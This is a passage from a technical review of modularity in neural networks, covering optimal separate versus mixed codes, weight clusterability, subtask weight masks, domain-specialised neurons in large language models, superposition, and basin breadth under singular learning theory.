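| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), equally likely | 0 | 3 | 2 |

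In the second row, *x* and *y* are strongly correlated, but the separate code still requires less activity. Both variables can be at their lowest at the same time, and however rarely this happens, a unit that adds them needs a large constant. In the third row, the variables are uncorrelated, but an extreme value of one rules out an extreme value of the other. The sum and the difference never go below −1, so the mixed units need constants of only 0.71, and the mixed code requires less activity. The variables are dependent in both rows, so independence can't explain why the results differ.

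Dorrell and colleagues give an exact condition for when the most efficient linear code is fully separate. They calculate a shape, usually an ellipse, from the lowest value of each variable and the correlations between the variables. The code is fully separate if and only if the outline drawn tightly around the data encloses this shape. In the first and third rows of the table, the shape is a circle of radius 1. The points in the first row form a square that encloses the circle, but those in the third row form a diamond that doesn't. In one test, removing a single data point changed the most efficient code from separate to mixed.

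The same pattern appeared in nonlinear networks, although the theorem doesn't cover them. In a version of the what-and-where task, a network had to report which of nine regions contained a lit pixel and which of nine positions the pixel occupied within that region. With non-negative activity and penalties on activity and weights, separate units represented the two answers when all combinations were equally likely. Removing combinations of extreme values mixed the two answers within units much more than removing combinations along the diagonal or correlating the answers while keeping every extreme combination.

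The range condition also explains why two experiments on grid cells gave different results. Grid cells are neurons that fire when an animal is at any of a set of places arranged in a hexagonal grid. In one experiment, the grids shifted towards places where rats found rewards, while in the other they continued to represent only position. Whittington and colleagues had attributed the difference to whether reward and position were independent. Dorrell and colleagues point out that reward and position weren't independent in either experiment, but only the second allowed every combination of the two. In simulations, networks kept separate units for position and reward unless the rewards had fixed locations in every room.

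One very rare combination can determine the best code because the theory requires a network to reproduce every example perfectly. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, the best code ignored extremely rare combinations. How rare a combination can be and still affect the best code therefore depends on how accurate the network has to be.

Correlations can still mislead a researcher about what units do. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated but could occur in any combination. Each unit represented only one object. When the researchers analysed the units as if they knew about only two of the objects, the units that represented the third appeared to respond to a mixture of the other two.

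## How modular trained networks are

Most of the experiments described so far used networks small enough to draw and added something that might encourage modules, such as a penalty, noise or a changing goal. Ordinary networks trained without such additions are a harder case. Some researchers have looked for clusters in their weights, and others for parts that matter for only one kind of task.

### Clusters in the weights

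Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, took the strength of a connection to be the size of its weight, ignoring the sign. An algorithm then divided each network's units into a fixed number of groups, usually 12, while trying to minimise a quantity called the normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σ c/d

The sum is over the groups. *c* is the total strength of the connections that leave a group, and *d* is the sum of the degrees of its units, as in the formula for Q but with each connection weighted by its strength. A follow-up, *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), halves the sum, which doesn't affect comparisons.

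For the two triangles joined by a single connection, c = 1 and d = 7 for each triangle, so the n-cut is 2/7. Dividing this by the number of groups gives 1/7. This is the chance that a connection leads out of its group if we pick a group at random and then pick one of its connection ends at random, weighted by connection strength.

A low n-cut might only mean that a few weights are much larger than the rest, since the algorithm can exploit any unevenness. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer, divided the shuffled network the same way and compared the results. Subtracting Qrand from Q serves the same purpose.

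The networks had four hidden layers of 256 units and were trained to recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing, some of them with dropout. Pruning then gradually removed 90% of the weights. The table gives the average share of connection strength that leaves a group when the algorithm divides the pruned networks into ten groups.

| Images | Dropout | Trained network | Same weights, shuffled |
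|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | No | 71% | 74% |
| Digits | Yes | 67% | 74% |
| Clothing | No | 70% | 73% |
| Clothing | Yes | 65% | 73% |

The difference is very reliable but small. Of the 40 networks behind these figures, 39 were more clusterable than all 320 shuffled versions, but about two-thirds of the connection strength still leaves the groups. If a module should interact only weakly with the rest of the system, these groups hardly qualify. With four groups instead of ten, between 43% and 50% of the strength leaves them. With two groups, no network was significantly more clusterable than its shuffled versions.

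Pruning lowered the n-cut, as one would expect if connection costs produce modules. Dropout lowered it too, both in absolute terms and relative to shuffled networks. That fits Qian and colleagues' finding that dropout can produce modules in much smaller networks. The usual weight penalties had less consistent effects. Before pruning, penalizing either absolute or squared weights lowered the n-cut but made the networks less clusterable relative to their shuffled versions. Networks with the squared penalty sometimes had an n-cut near zero only because a few units had become almost disconnected from the rest.

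Recognising a digit has no obvious subtasks, so Filan and colleagues also tried a problem that has them. They put two small images side by side and trained networks to add the two classes, keeping only the last digit of the sum. In a control, both halves always showed the same class, and the network only had to name it. The networks that had to add were more clusterable relative to their shuffled versions, though their n-cut was no lower. So the task's structure had at most a modest effect on how the weights were arranged.

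Convolutional networks, which scan an image with many small filters, gave mixed results. A medium-sized network trained on small colour photographs was usually no more clusterable than its shuffled versions unless the researchers used both dropout and pruning. But all six of the larger networks, which other researchers had trained on ImageNet photographs, were more clusterable than at least 99% of their shuffled versions. One of them had an especially low n-cut, probably because its designers built it from parallel branches.

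Networks trained in the ordinary way are also less modular than they could be without losing accuracy. When the researchers divided the hidden units into ten groups before training and strengthened the connections within each group, the layered networks ended up more clusterable and just as accurate. So the final structure depends partly on the starting point, as it did in Johnston and Fusi's networks.

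### Weights that serve one operation

Clusters of weights need not correspond to different jobs. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for jobs directly, by finding which weights of a trained network a given subtask needs. Their method works as follows:

1. Train the network on the whole task, then freeze its weights.
2. Give every weight a switch that either keeps it or sets it to zero.
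3. Train the switches by gradient descent on one subtask, with a penalty for each weight that stays on.

The weights that remain on are the module for that subtask. Each switch must be fully on or off, because otherwise the training could rescale weights and create an ability that the original network didn't have. Gradient descent can't adjust such a switch directly, so the method adjusts the probability that each switch is on and fixes the positions at the end.

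One network learned to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, with an extra input specifying the operation. Both operations used the same input and output units, which should have encouraged them to share weights. The network still partly separated them. They shared many weights in the first and last layers, but fewer in the hidden layers between. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

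In a second test, a network had to add two separate pairs of numbers, each with its own inputs and outputs. The researchers presented one pair at a time so that the network could use a single adder for both, but it still learned addition twice. When the researchers removed every weight needed for the first pair, accuracy on that pair fell from 100% to 20%, while accuracy on the second pair only fell to 94%. In a recurrent network, accuracy after the removal was 2% on the first pair and 100% on the second.

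Reuse was also rare when it would have been easier. The researchers trained a network on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently. A new first layer could have unscrambled the image and passed it to the existing later layers. Instead, each task mostly used new weights, and tasks shared many weights only once few unused ones were left. Béna and Goodman also found that scarcity matters, but in their experiment it led to more specialisation rather than more sharing.

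Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard because the same weights must both move information to the right place and transform it. To use one adder for both pairs of numbers, a network would have to bring each pair to it in the same format, and nothing in training encourages this.

A system can be modular without reusing its modules. The modular circuits that Kashtan and Alon evolved contained two separate XOR modules, and people have two kidneys. But modularity is less useful without reuse. A researcher who had worked out how the first adder works couldn't assume that the second works the same way, and improving one wouldn't help the other.

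The same study found a more serious failure on a language task, in which networks translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. The researchers trained networks on all kinds of commands, then trained the switches on a set in which "jump" only appeared by itself, while other verbs appeared in combinations. The switches removed weights that the networks needed for "jump" in combinations. A network with one rule for "twice" would have kept that rule and could still have applied it to "jump", so the networks seem to have stored particular combinations as well as, or instead of, a general rule. The theory of changing goals would suggest the opposite, since it depends on reusing parts in new combinations.

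The method also found specialised weights in image classifiers. Removing the weights that only one class needed greatly reduced accuracy on that class and hardly affected accuracy on the others. A network without its airplane weights tended to misclassify airplanes as birds or ships, perhaps because all three often appear against a blue background.

### Brain-like divisions in language models

These networks are tiny compared with current language models. The most extensive study of modules in larger networks is *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026). It examines whether language models have divisions like those in the human brain, which has largely separate networks for language, formal reasoning such as arithmetic and logic, reasoning about other people's minds, and reasoning about physical objects.

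The study used 46 tasks from these four domains and six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers. For example, "the keys" should be followed by "are", and "the key" by "is". An arithmetic pair might be 65 + 16 and 86 + 16. In a physical pair, one prompt might ask whether a rubber duck floats or sinks, and the other might ask the same about an iron chain.

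To find the neurons that matter for a task, Han and colleagues used attribution patching. Its purpose is to estimate what would happen to the answer if a neuron's activity on one prompt were replaced with its activity on the other. Making the replacement separately for each of more than a million neurons would take far too long, so the method approximates the effect from slopes, which a computer can calculate for all neurons at once:

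attribution = (activity on original − activity on alternative) × slope

The slope is how quickly the model's preference for the right answer rises with the neuron's activity. Suppose a neuron's activity is 3 for "the keys" and 1 for "the key", and each unit of activity adds 0.5 to the preference for "are" over "is". Its attribution is then (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1. A neuron that detects plurals but doesn't affect the verb scores 0, and so does a neuron that affects the verb but is equally active for both prompts.

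For each task, the researchers added up these scores over all the pairs and kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest totals, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They then measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. The difference was significant in every model.

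Attribution is only an estimate, so Han and colleagues also tested the neurons by ablation. While the model did one task, they gave the top neurons for another task the activity they would have had on the alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. A pair of prompts counted as correct only if the model got both right, so guessing would give 25%.

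The domains differed considerably, as the table shows.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on own domain (points) | Loss on other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

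Language is the most clearly separate domain. For social reasoning, the difference between the two losses was not statistically significant. The overall average loss of 25.9 points depends heavily on formal reasoning, which supplies about two-thirds of the within-domain task pairs. Many of those tasks are closely related, such as addition in digits and addition in words. If each domain counted equally, the average loss would be about 19 points.

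In one illustration, the researchers asked a model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from a fresh one. With its language neurons disabled, the model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes, while disabling its physical-reasoning neurons left the grammar intact but made the physics wrong. They disabled the top 5% of neurons because disabling fewer would have had less visible effects in a single answer.

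### How separate the domains are

If each of two tasks has 1,000 top neurons, an overlap of 12.9% means they share about 230 of them, so even tasks in the same domain mostly depend on different neurons. Tasks in different domains, with an overlap of 3.0%, share about 58. That is still far more than the single neuron they would share on average if each set were a random 0.1% of the model. Tasks therefore overlap much less across domains than within them, but the domains aren't independent.

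The separation is also strongest among the highest-ranked neurons. When the researchers took the top 5% for each task instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them, a ratio of only 1.4. They point out that the overlap between any two sets must eventually rise as the sets grow, but ablation showed a similar trend. In the model they used for this test, disabling the top 5% lowered performance by 43 points within a domain and by nearly 17 points in other domains. So each domain seems to rely on a small core of specialised neurons and on many others that are much less specialised.

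The kind of ablation also matters. Giving a neuron its activity from the alternative prompt both removes information and pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In the same model, this lowered performance within formal reasoning by 32.9 points, whereas setting the neurons to their average activity lowered it by 8.0. For physical reasoning, the losses were 14.9 points with the first method and 1.8 with the second. The losses in other domains were also smaller with the second method, so the pattern remained, but the model can evidently do without most of its specialised neurons' contribution much of the time.

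Tasks in the same domain may share neurons simply because their prompts look alike. Seven of the nine physical tasks begin with the same question and use the same format, and tasks about people share vocabulary. Han and colleagues therefore compared their results with several measures of prompt similarity. Grouping tasks by neuron overlap recovered the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best similarity measure scored 0.39. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than their prompt similarity would predict, although this effect was much smaller with the most sophisticated measure.

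As a further check, they ran the method on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model that could do most of the language tasks but almost none of the reasoning tasks. Its overlap was still 2.67 times as high within domains as between them, but mostly because of language. Without language, the ratio fell to 1.57. GPT-2 therefore showed nothing comparable to the fourfold division in the large models.

The comparison suggests that the divisions depend on a model's ability to do the tasks, but GPT-2 is a weaker control than it seems. It did worse than guessing because it usually gave the same answer to both prompts in a pair. If a model barely distinguishes the two prompts, attribution patching has little to measure and might miss modules that exist. GPT-2 also differs from the other models in size and training data, not just in ability.

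A model before training would be another useful comparison. Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, followed a model with 410 million weights from its random starting point through the first stage of training. Two of their tasks were almost identical and asked for the right noun after words like "this" and "those". One used regular nouns such as "boys", and the other used irregular ones such as "axes". Before any training, the two tasks already shared 15.3% of their top neurons, compared with about 3% for either of them and a version with an adjective before the noun. (These figures are shares of one task's set, and each set contained the top 1% of neurons, so they are not comparable with Han and colleagues' percentages.)

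Overlap in a random network can't come from a learned grammar module. It more likely arises because the network responds to similar prompts in similar ways. Overlap alone is therefore weak evidence that training has produced a module. The ablation results are better evidence because they concern tasks that a model can do.

Training increased the overlap in two sudden jumps, to more than 50% after about 80 steps. The model was not yet learning the physical tasks, and these remained no more similar to each other than to tasks in other domains. Li and Li conclude that conflict between tasks can't be the origin of the divisions, since some of them exist before learning. That conclusion seems too strong, because conflict might still explain why the divisions grow, and the evidence comes from two short runs of one small model.

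Han and colleagues suggest that interference causes this specialisation. Predicting the last words of a detective novel could require logic, physics and an understanding of motives at once, and separate neurons would keep these from interfering with each other. They also note that nothing in the training objective penalised active neurons, so an energy cost like the brain's can't be necessary for this kind of specialisation. But they compared finished models without varying their training, so the interference explanation is a conjecture.

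This work did not measure the connections between neurons. The neurons for all four domains lie mostly in the same middle and later layers, and only language has a substantial share in the early ones. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total that all later layers take as input, so a neuron in one domain can easily affect neurons in another. The models have functional specialisation, but whether they have structural modularity is still an open question.

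### Other ways of finding the neurons

Earlier searches gave less clear results. Some used a localiser, a technique from neuroscience that picks out neurons by comparing their activity on one kind of material with their activity on a control. According to Han and colleagues, a 2025 study by AlKhamissi and others used this technique to find language neurons and showed that language tasks depended on them, but had mixed results when looking for reasoning neurons. A 2026 study by Hanna and others found some separation between grammatical tasks and tasks that use language for reasoning or recalling facts, but it treated the reasoning and recall tasks as one category.

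Part of the disagreement may come from the methods. A localiser finds neurons that respond to a kind of input, whereas attribution patching finds neurons that affect the model's answer, and a neuron can respond to the input without affecting the answer.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped the neurons of a three-billion-parameter model into 10, 15 or 20 modules without starting from a list of domains. They then had a language model summarise the texts that most activated each module, and every module received a recognisable label. One of the ten modules was for writing, which split into creative, formal and professional writing when there were twenty. Modules for abilities with many uses, such as translation, often lay in the middle of the map of modules, where the others met.

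The labels suggest that the groups aren't arbitrary, but they are weaker evidence than ablation, because a language model asked to summarise a set of texts will nearly always find something the texts have in common. Since the researchers chose the number of modules, the hierarchy may reflect how finely they divided the neurons.

### Neurons that every task needs

Other neurons seem to matter for many different tasks. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, gave models four prompts, on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and a multilingual task, and looked for neurons among the most active on all of them. They then disabled the ones most active overall. In one model with eight billion weights, disabling 90 neurons out of more than a million reduced its score to zero on tests of all four abilities. Disabling 90 random neurons made almost no difference. The researchers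 call the important ones keystone neurons and found them in every family of models they tested.

Different sets of prompts led to mostly the same neurons. Setting these neurons to their average activity damaged the model as much as switching them off, so a fixed level of activity was not enough to keep it working. The score of zero suggests that the model stopped giving usable answers, because a model that had only lost the knowledge would still get about a quarter of the questions right by guessing on a test with four options.

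This is compatible with the evidence for specialised neurons. A model may have distinct domains and still be far from decomposable into parts that work on their own, just as an animal's organs are modules even though stopping its heart ends everything else it does. The results also depend heavily on the method. Attribution patching gives a low score to any neuron that is about equally active on both prompts in a pair, however much the model relies on it, so it could easily miss keystone neurons, which are always strongly active. Ji and colleagues also use the word "neuron" more broadly, for any row or column of a weight matrix, so some of theirs are in parts of the model that Han and colleagues did not examine.

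### Weights and the flow of information

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Weights are the easiest to measure, but they can be a poor guide to how much one part influences another, as the face-and-voice network in the first section showed. A less contrived problem is that a unit's weights have no natural scale. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 does not change what the network computes, but it usually changes the network's n-cut.

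The amount of information that a connection carries also depends on the activity of the unit it comes from. A connection with a weight of 5 carries no information about the input if that unit's activity is always 1, while one with a weight of 0.1 can carry a lot if the activity ranges from 0 to 100. *Functional Modularity in Mind and Machine* points out that ReLU networks can switch off parts of a hidden layer depending on the input, so the connections that matter for one input may be idle for another.

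The AI Safety Camp team that Wentworth mentored treated how to measure modularity as a research question, and titled one of its 2022 posts *What Is The True Name of Modularity?* An obvious candidate is mutual information, which Tomoda and colleagues used as a training penalty. It doesn't depend on the scale of the weights, and it doesn't count signals that cancel out.

However, mutual information can be high even when there is no communication. If two unconnected networks each receive the same random bit and copy it, either network's activity completely reveals the other's. Their mutual information is then one bit, the maximum possible, because they share an input. The same would happen in a network whose left and right halves received two pictures of the same digit.

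An experimenter can tell the difference by intervening. If she flips the bit in the first network without changing the input, the second network doesn't change, so no information flows between them. In the face-and-voice example, a change to the original unit made far enough upstream also changes its copy, so the signals still cancel. If she changes only the copy, they no longer cancel, and the face half is disturbed. So even a measure based on interventions needs a rule about which interventions count. The natural choice is to allow only changes that could occur in normal operation, which is also why Han and colleagues took their replacement activity from a real prompt.

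### Modules that aren't made of neurons

All these methods look for modules made of whole neurons or whole weights, but a network can separate its work in other ways. In the earlier rotation example, one unit represents 0.71(x + y) and another represents 0.71(x − y). Disabling either unit damages the network's representation of both *x* and *y*, so the two appear not to be separate. But the sum of the two activities is a multiple of *x*, and their difference is a multiple of *y*, so removing only the sum would damage only *x*.

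Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for hidden divisions of this kind by trying to split a layer's activity into a part for one function, a part for another and a remainder. In the strictest version, each part had to be a set of units. A looser version could first rotate the activity, as in the example, and the loosest could apply almost any reversible linear transformation.

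Saha and colleagues tested recurrent networks on some of the tasks that Yang and colleagues had used, such as responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus or identifying the stronger of two stimuli. Yang and colleagues had found that units form clusters only with some activation functions, and not with tanh, a smooth S-shaped one. Saha and colleagues scored each division of a network by how selectively removing one part impaired one task. In tanh networks, the score was 0 for sets of units, 0.37 after a rotation and 0.47 after a general transformation. In networks that do form clusters, it was 0.59 for sets of units and rose to about 0.7. The tanh networks were therefore modular to some extent, but their modules were not sets of units.

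The researchers split an image classifier's representation into one part for a picture's content and another for its artistic style, then found each picture's nearest neighbours within each part. When each part was a set of units, neighbours in the style part were only 1.1 times as likely to share the picture's style as neighbours in the content part. When the representation was first put through a general transformation, style neighbours were 16 times as likely to do so. Grammar and meaning separated in a similar way in language models.

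These last results are weaker than those for the recurrent networks because Saha and colleagues did not remove either part and test what the model could still do. They show that the two kinds of information can be separated, but not that the model uses them separately. A flexible enough transformation might also create a division that wasn't there. The researchers report control experiments to guard against this, but the risk is still a reason to prefer the least flexible transformation that works.

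Even a general transformation fails if a layer has more features than units. This is called superposition. Two units can represent three features if each feature has its own direction in the plane of their activities:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87).

If only one feature is present at a time, the next layer can identify it by projecting the activity onto each feature's direction. The projection is 1 for the feature that is present and −0.5 for the other two, and a ReLU sets the negative values to zero. Both units help represent the second and third features, so neither unit is dedicated to a single feature. No rotation or other linear transformation can give each of the three features its own unit, because a plane has only two independent directions. The arrangement works only if features rarely occur together, which is probably true of most features a language model has to represent.

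Superposition makes it hard to define modules as groups of neurons, since a neuron may belong to several at once. Some methods from 2025 therefore decompose a network's parameters instead. They write a table of weights as a sum of simpler tables and treat each of those as a possible part. For instance, the table with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) is the sum of one with rows

(1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5)

and one with rows

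(0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5).

The first table responds only to the sum of the two inputs, and the second only to their difference. Every weight in the original contributes to both, so Csordás and colleagues' switches, which keep or remove whole weights, cannot separate them.

The same table is also the sum of many other pairs of tables. For example, it is the sum of a table with rows (2, 1) and (0, 0) and a table with rows (0, 0) and (1, 2), which assigns one part to each output unit. Choosing between these decompositions requires a further criterion, such as preferring the one that needs the fewest parts for a typical input. By this criterion, the first decomposition is better if the two inputs are usually equal, because the table for their difference then contributes nothing, and the second is better if the network usually needs only one of its outputs. The modules therefore depend on the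 data as well as the weights, and two researchers with different criteria could reasonably find different modules in the same network.

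## Whether the biological arguments carry over to gradient descent

A selection theorem for modularity in trained networks would need four ingredients:

1. a class of tasks, such as all tasks that combine separate subtasks, rather than a single example like the retina task
2. an optimiser, which here means gradient descent from random starting weights
3. a measure of modularity
4. a proof, or at least a claim that survives experiments, that the optimiser prefers modular solutions to non-modular ones that do the task equally well

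Each biological argument supplies some of these, but none supplies all four for the networks people train today. Theories based on evolvability specify an optimiser, a population under mutation and selection, and explain how modules would help it. They are weakest on the preference, because the benefit comes later and selection for it is indirect. Kashtan and colleagues' solvable model of changing goals follows gradient descent and gives exact conditions under which the weights form blocks. But it has only one layer, so there is no choice between networks with identical behaviour.

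Clune and colleagues showed that connection costs favor modular networks, but they used a genetic algorithm on a few small problems. Shi and colleagues' theorem about absolute penalties covers a class of tasks, but only for linear models. The theorems about energy costs identify the code with the lowest energy cost, but they don't prove that training finds it. *Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations Depends on Task Variable Range Independence*, another version of Dorrell and colleagues' work, extends to partially nonlinear settings, but it too describes optimal codes. The interference argument has no comparable theorem. Networks with separate modules sometimes learn two tasks better, but that only shows that a modular solution exists and is useful.

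Mayer, Francoso Dal Piccol Sotto and Garcke (2022), in *The Elements of Flexibility for Task-Performing Systems*, proposed a common mathematical language for such questions. They treat flexibility as the optimisation problem of finding the design that is easiest to adapt from one task to another. Modularity is one of six features, along with hierarchy and weak links, that they found biologists linking to flexibility. A theorem would have to settle whether any of these features promotes flexibility in general, and they leave that question open.

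### The premises in ordinary training

The table compares what the biological arguments assume with what happens when someone trains a network in the usual way.

| Premise | Does it hold? | Nearest counterpart in training |
|---|---|---|
| A population under mutation | No | Random batches make the steps noisy, but training doesn't copy or select networks |
| Indirect selection for future adaptation | No | Developers may reuse networks that adapt well, but each training step only reduces the present loss |
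| Goals that change | Partly | Each random batch gives a slightly different loss |
| Costly connections | Partly | Weight decay shrinks weights, and pruning removes them |
| Noisy or costly activity | Partly, if the developer uses dropout | Dropout acts like noise that grows with activity, but nothing charges for energy |
| Conflicting tasks | Often | Mixed training data can pull the same weight in opposite directions |

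The comparison between random batches and changing goals is weak because a network takes only one small step per batch. Suppose that half the training examples call for AND and half for OR, and the input doesn't indicate which. Under squared error, the output for a single object, where AND gives 0 and OR gives 1, will settle near 0.5. The network never has to switch from a goal it has learned well to another, so it gains nothing from being easy to switch.

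Weight decay shrinks connections without removing them. Pruning removes them, but developers often apply it after the network has found a solution. The mutation rule doesn't carry over neatly either, because gradient descent adds its changes to the weights. In a chain of two weights, however, each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, which slows the growth of very weak paths.

The biological premise that carries over best to gradient descent is that tasks conflict. A language model trains on grammar, arithmetic and stories about people at the same time, and its neurons specialise to some extent. But a large network has many ways to resolve a conflict without separating the tasks, so tasks can conflict without the network becoming modular.

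### Solutions that take up more room

Gradient descent might favour modular solutions even with a fixed goal and no cost on connections. A large network can usually fit its training data with many different settings of its weights, and training from a random starting point may be more likely to reach the kind of solution that occupies a larger region of the space of possible weights. The region around a solution is called its basin, and a basin is broad if the weights can change a lot before the error rises much. If modular solutions had broader basins, training might reach them more often.

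An informal argument for this is that we can rearrange the inside of a module in many ways without changing what it passes to the rest of the network. A commenter objected that the same is true of a non-modular network if we treat it as one module.

Counting the weights in a small linear network supports the objection. A network that passes two signals unchanged through two hidden units to two outputs has eight weights, four in each layer. Each output must depend on its own input with a strength of 1 and on the other input with a strength of 0, which makes four conditions. That leaves 8 − 4 = 4 independent ways to change the weights without raising the error.

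Two of these directions keep the pathways separate. They make one hidden signal stronger in the first layer and weaken it by the same factor in the second. The other two mix the pathways. For example, the first layer can have rows

(1, 0) and (*t*, 1)

if the second has rows

(1, 0) and (−*t*, 1).

The first layer adds *t* times the first signal to the second, and the second layer subtracts it, so the error is zero for every value of *t*. The separate network, with *t* = 0, therefore lies on the same zero-error surface as the mixed ones, and its weights can change in just as many directions without raising the error. Nearly all networks on that surface are mixed, so one picked at random would almost never be modular. Weight decay penalizes movement in three of the four directions but leaves rotation free, and rotation mixes the signals.

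The count is different when the mixing uses extra units. In the face-and-voice network from the first section, a voice unit and its copy send cancelling signals to a face unit. Suppose the copy has four incoming weights, which carry four independent signals, and the original's incoming weights can't change because the voice half depends on them. Then six weights can change: the four into the copy and the two from the original and the copy to the face unit.

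In the mixed version, those two connections have weights of +1 and −1, and there are only two free directions. The two weights can grow or shrink together, or the copy's incoming weights can all grow while its outgoing weight shrinks to compensate. Any other change spoils the cancellation. In the modular version, both connections are at zero, so there are four free directions. All four of the copy's incoming weights can change freely because nothing uses its signal.

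But the extra freedom comes from the idle copy, and a non-modular network with idle units would have similar freedom. A missing connection also provides less freedom than it might seem to. In a network where every unit could connect to the next layer, a missing connection is a weight that must stay at zero whenever its signal would disturb the output, and this constrains the weights like any other condition. The count therefore favours solutions that use few units and avoid delicate cancellations. Modular solutions may often do both, but some non-modular solutions do too.

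### Where flat directions come from

In *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, part of the AI Safety Camp project, CallumMcDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022) tried to explain what determines a basin's breadth. They considered networks that fit their training data perfectly and asked how fast the loss rises when the weights change slightly. To a first approximation, this depends on how strongly the output responds to each weight on each training example. If two weights affect the output in the same way on every example, one can rise while the other falls, and the loss stays the same.

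For example, suppose a network's output is

*a* + *bx* + *cx*²,

and every input *x* in the training data is either 0 or 1. Then *x*² always equals *x*, so only the sum of *b* and *c* matters, and the network has one flat direction. If the data also included *x* = 2, the two terms would differ and the flat direction would disappear. The number of flat directions is the number of weights minus the number of independent features, where a feature is the output's response to a weight. Smaller features make the basin broader too, because changing their weights does less to the output.

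This doesn't obviously favour modules. Callum McDougall and colleagues note that features are independent if they depend on different, independent parts of the input, and are more likely to overlap if they depend on the same part. So two modules that take separate inputs don't create flat directions just by being separate.

*Information Loss --> Basin flatness* suggests that an advantage might instead come from discarding information. It attributes flat basins mainly to the loss of information that distinguishes training examples, especially in the early layers. A left-object detector in the retina task loses such information when it reduces 16 patterns to a yes or no, but so does a non-modular network that keeps only the number of objects. If modules help, it would be because they can discard irrelevant details sooner, and nobody has shown that they generally do.

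The 2022 derivation also has technical limits. A commenter pointed out that it needs a squared-error loss or something close to it, and that "feature" had come to mean little more than the slope of the output with respect to a weight. *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* goes further, arguing that the useful information lies in how the outputs respond to the weights, so researchers might as well study that directly. A reply to that post cautions that some very different basins can't be told apart by their curvature.

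### What singular learning theory adds

The loss functions w⁴ and w⁶ both have zero curvature at their minimum, but the basin of w⁶ is broader. The copied voice unit shows another problem with using curvature to count free directions. When the copy's connections to the face unit are zero and its incoming weights still match the original's, there seem to be five free directions instead of four. The fifth raises one outgoing weight and lowers the other by the same amount. It disappears once the copy stops matching the original, so a network can't move freely along all five together, but a count based on curvature would still include the fifth.

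Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, avoids these problems by measuring volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of the region where the loss is within ε of its minimum. The learning coefficient is

λ = lim ε · d log V(ε) / dε

as ε approaches zero. Roughly speaking, V shrinks like ε to the power λ, so a smaller λ means that more volume remains as the allowed error falls. For a single weight with loss w², an allowed loss of 0.0001 gives a range of width 0.02, and λ is ½. With loss w⁴, the width is 0.2 and λ is ¼.

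In simple cases, λ is half the number of weights that aren't free, so it is (6 − 2)/2 = 2 for the mixed version of the copied unit and (6 − 4)/2 = 1 for the modular one. If the allowed error falls by a factor of 100, the region around the mixed version shrinks by a factor of about 10,000, and the region around the modular version by a factor of about 100.

The theory's main result here concerns a Bayesian learner, which starts with some probability for every possible setting of the weights and updates those probabilities after each example. After *n* examples, it prefers regions with a low value of

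*nL* + λ log *n*,

where *L* is the average loss per example in that region. If the two versions fit equally well, then after 1,000 examples the modular region is favoured by about 1,000 to 1, leaving aside constant factors. The learner would even accept a slightly worse fit. At *n* = 1,000, a region with λ = 1 still beats one with λ = 2 if its loss is higher by less than (log 1,000)/1,000, or about 0.007. At 100,000 examples, the limit is about 0.0001. Volume therefore matters most between solutions that perform almost equally well, which is the kind of choice that a selection theorem for modularity has to explain.

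Gradient descent isn't a Bayesian learner, though. It follows one path from one starting point, and it doesn't visit regions in proportion to their size. In the two-signal network, it stops wherever it first reaches the surface of perfect solutions. Once the error is zero on every example, the slope is zero for every batch, so even random batch selection no longer moves the weights. According to the reply to *Why I stopped being into basin broadness*, real training isn't Bayesian, but there is mathematical and experimental evidence that the Bayesian quantities are still relevant. That may be so, but a theorem about gradient descent would need to establish how closely real training matches Bayesian learning.

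### Degeneracy in real networks

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapted this theory to networks that haven't reached a perfect minimum. They call a network degenerate if many settings of its weights produce the same behaviour. To measure this, they replaced the ordinary loss with one that compares a network's outputs before and after a change to its weights. With the ordinary loss, two networks that made different mistakes but had the same average error would count as equivalent.

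They also did not take ε to zero, because a trained network contains some noise that makes little difference to what it does. The value of λ therefore depends on the tolerance ε. For example, if the loss is 0.01w² + w⁴, the w⁴ term dominates when *w* is around 1, and λ is close to ¼. When *w* is around 0.01, the w² term dominates, and λ is close to ½. How to choose the tolerance is an open problem.

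Bushnaq and colleagues identified three sources of degeneracy:

- The activities in a layer may be linearly dependent, so that some can be calculated from the others.
- The effects of a layer's units on the final output may be linearly dependent.
- Several ReLU units may switch on and off for exactly the same inputs.

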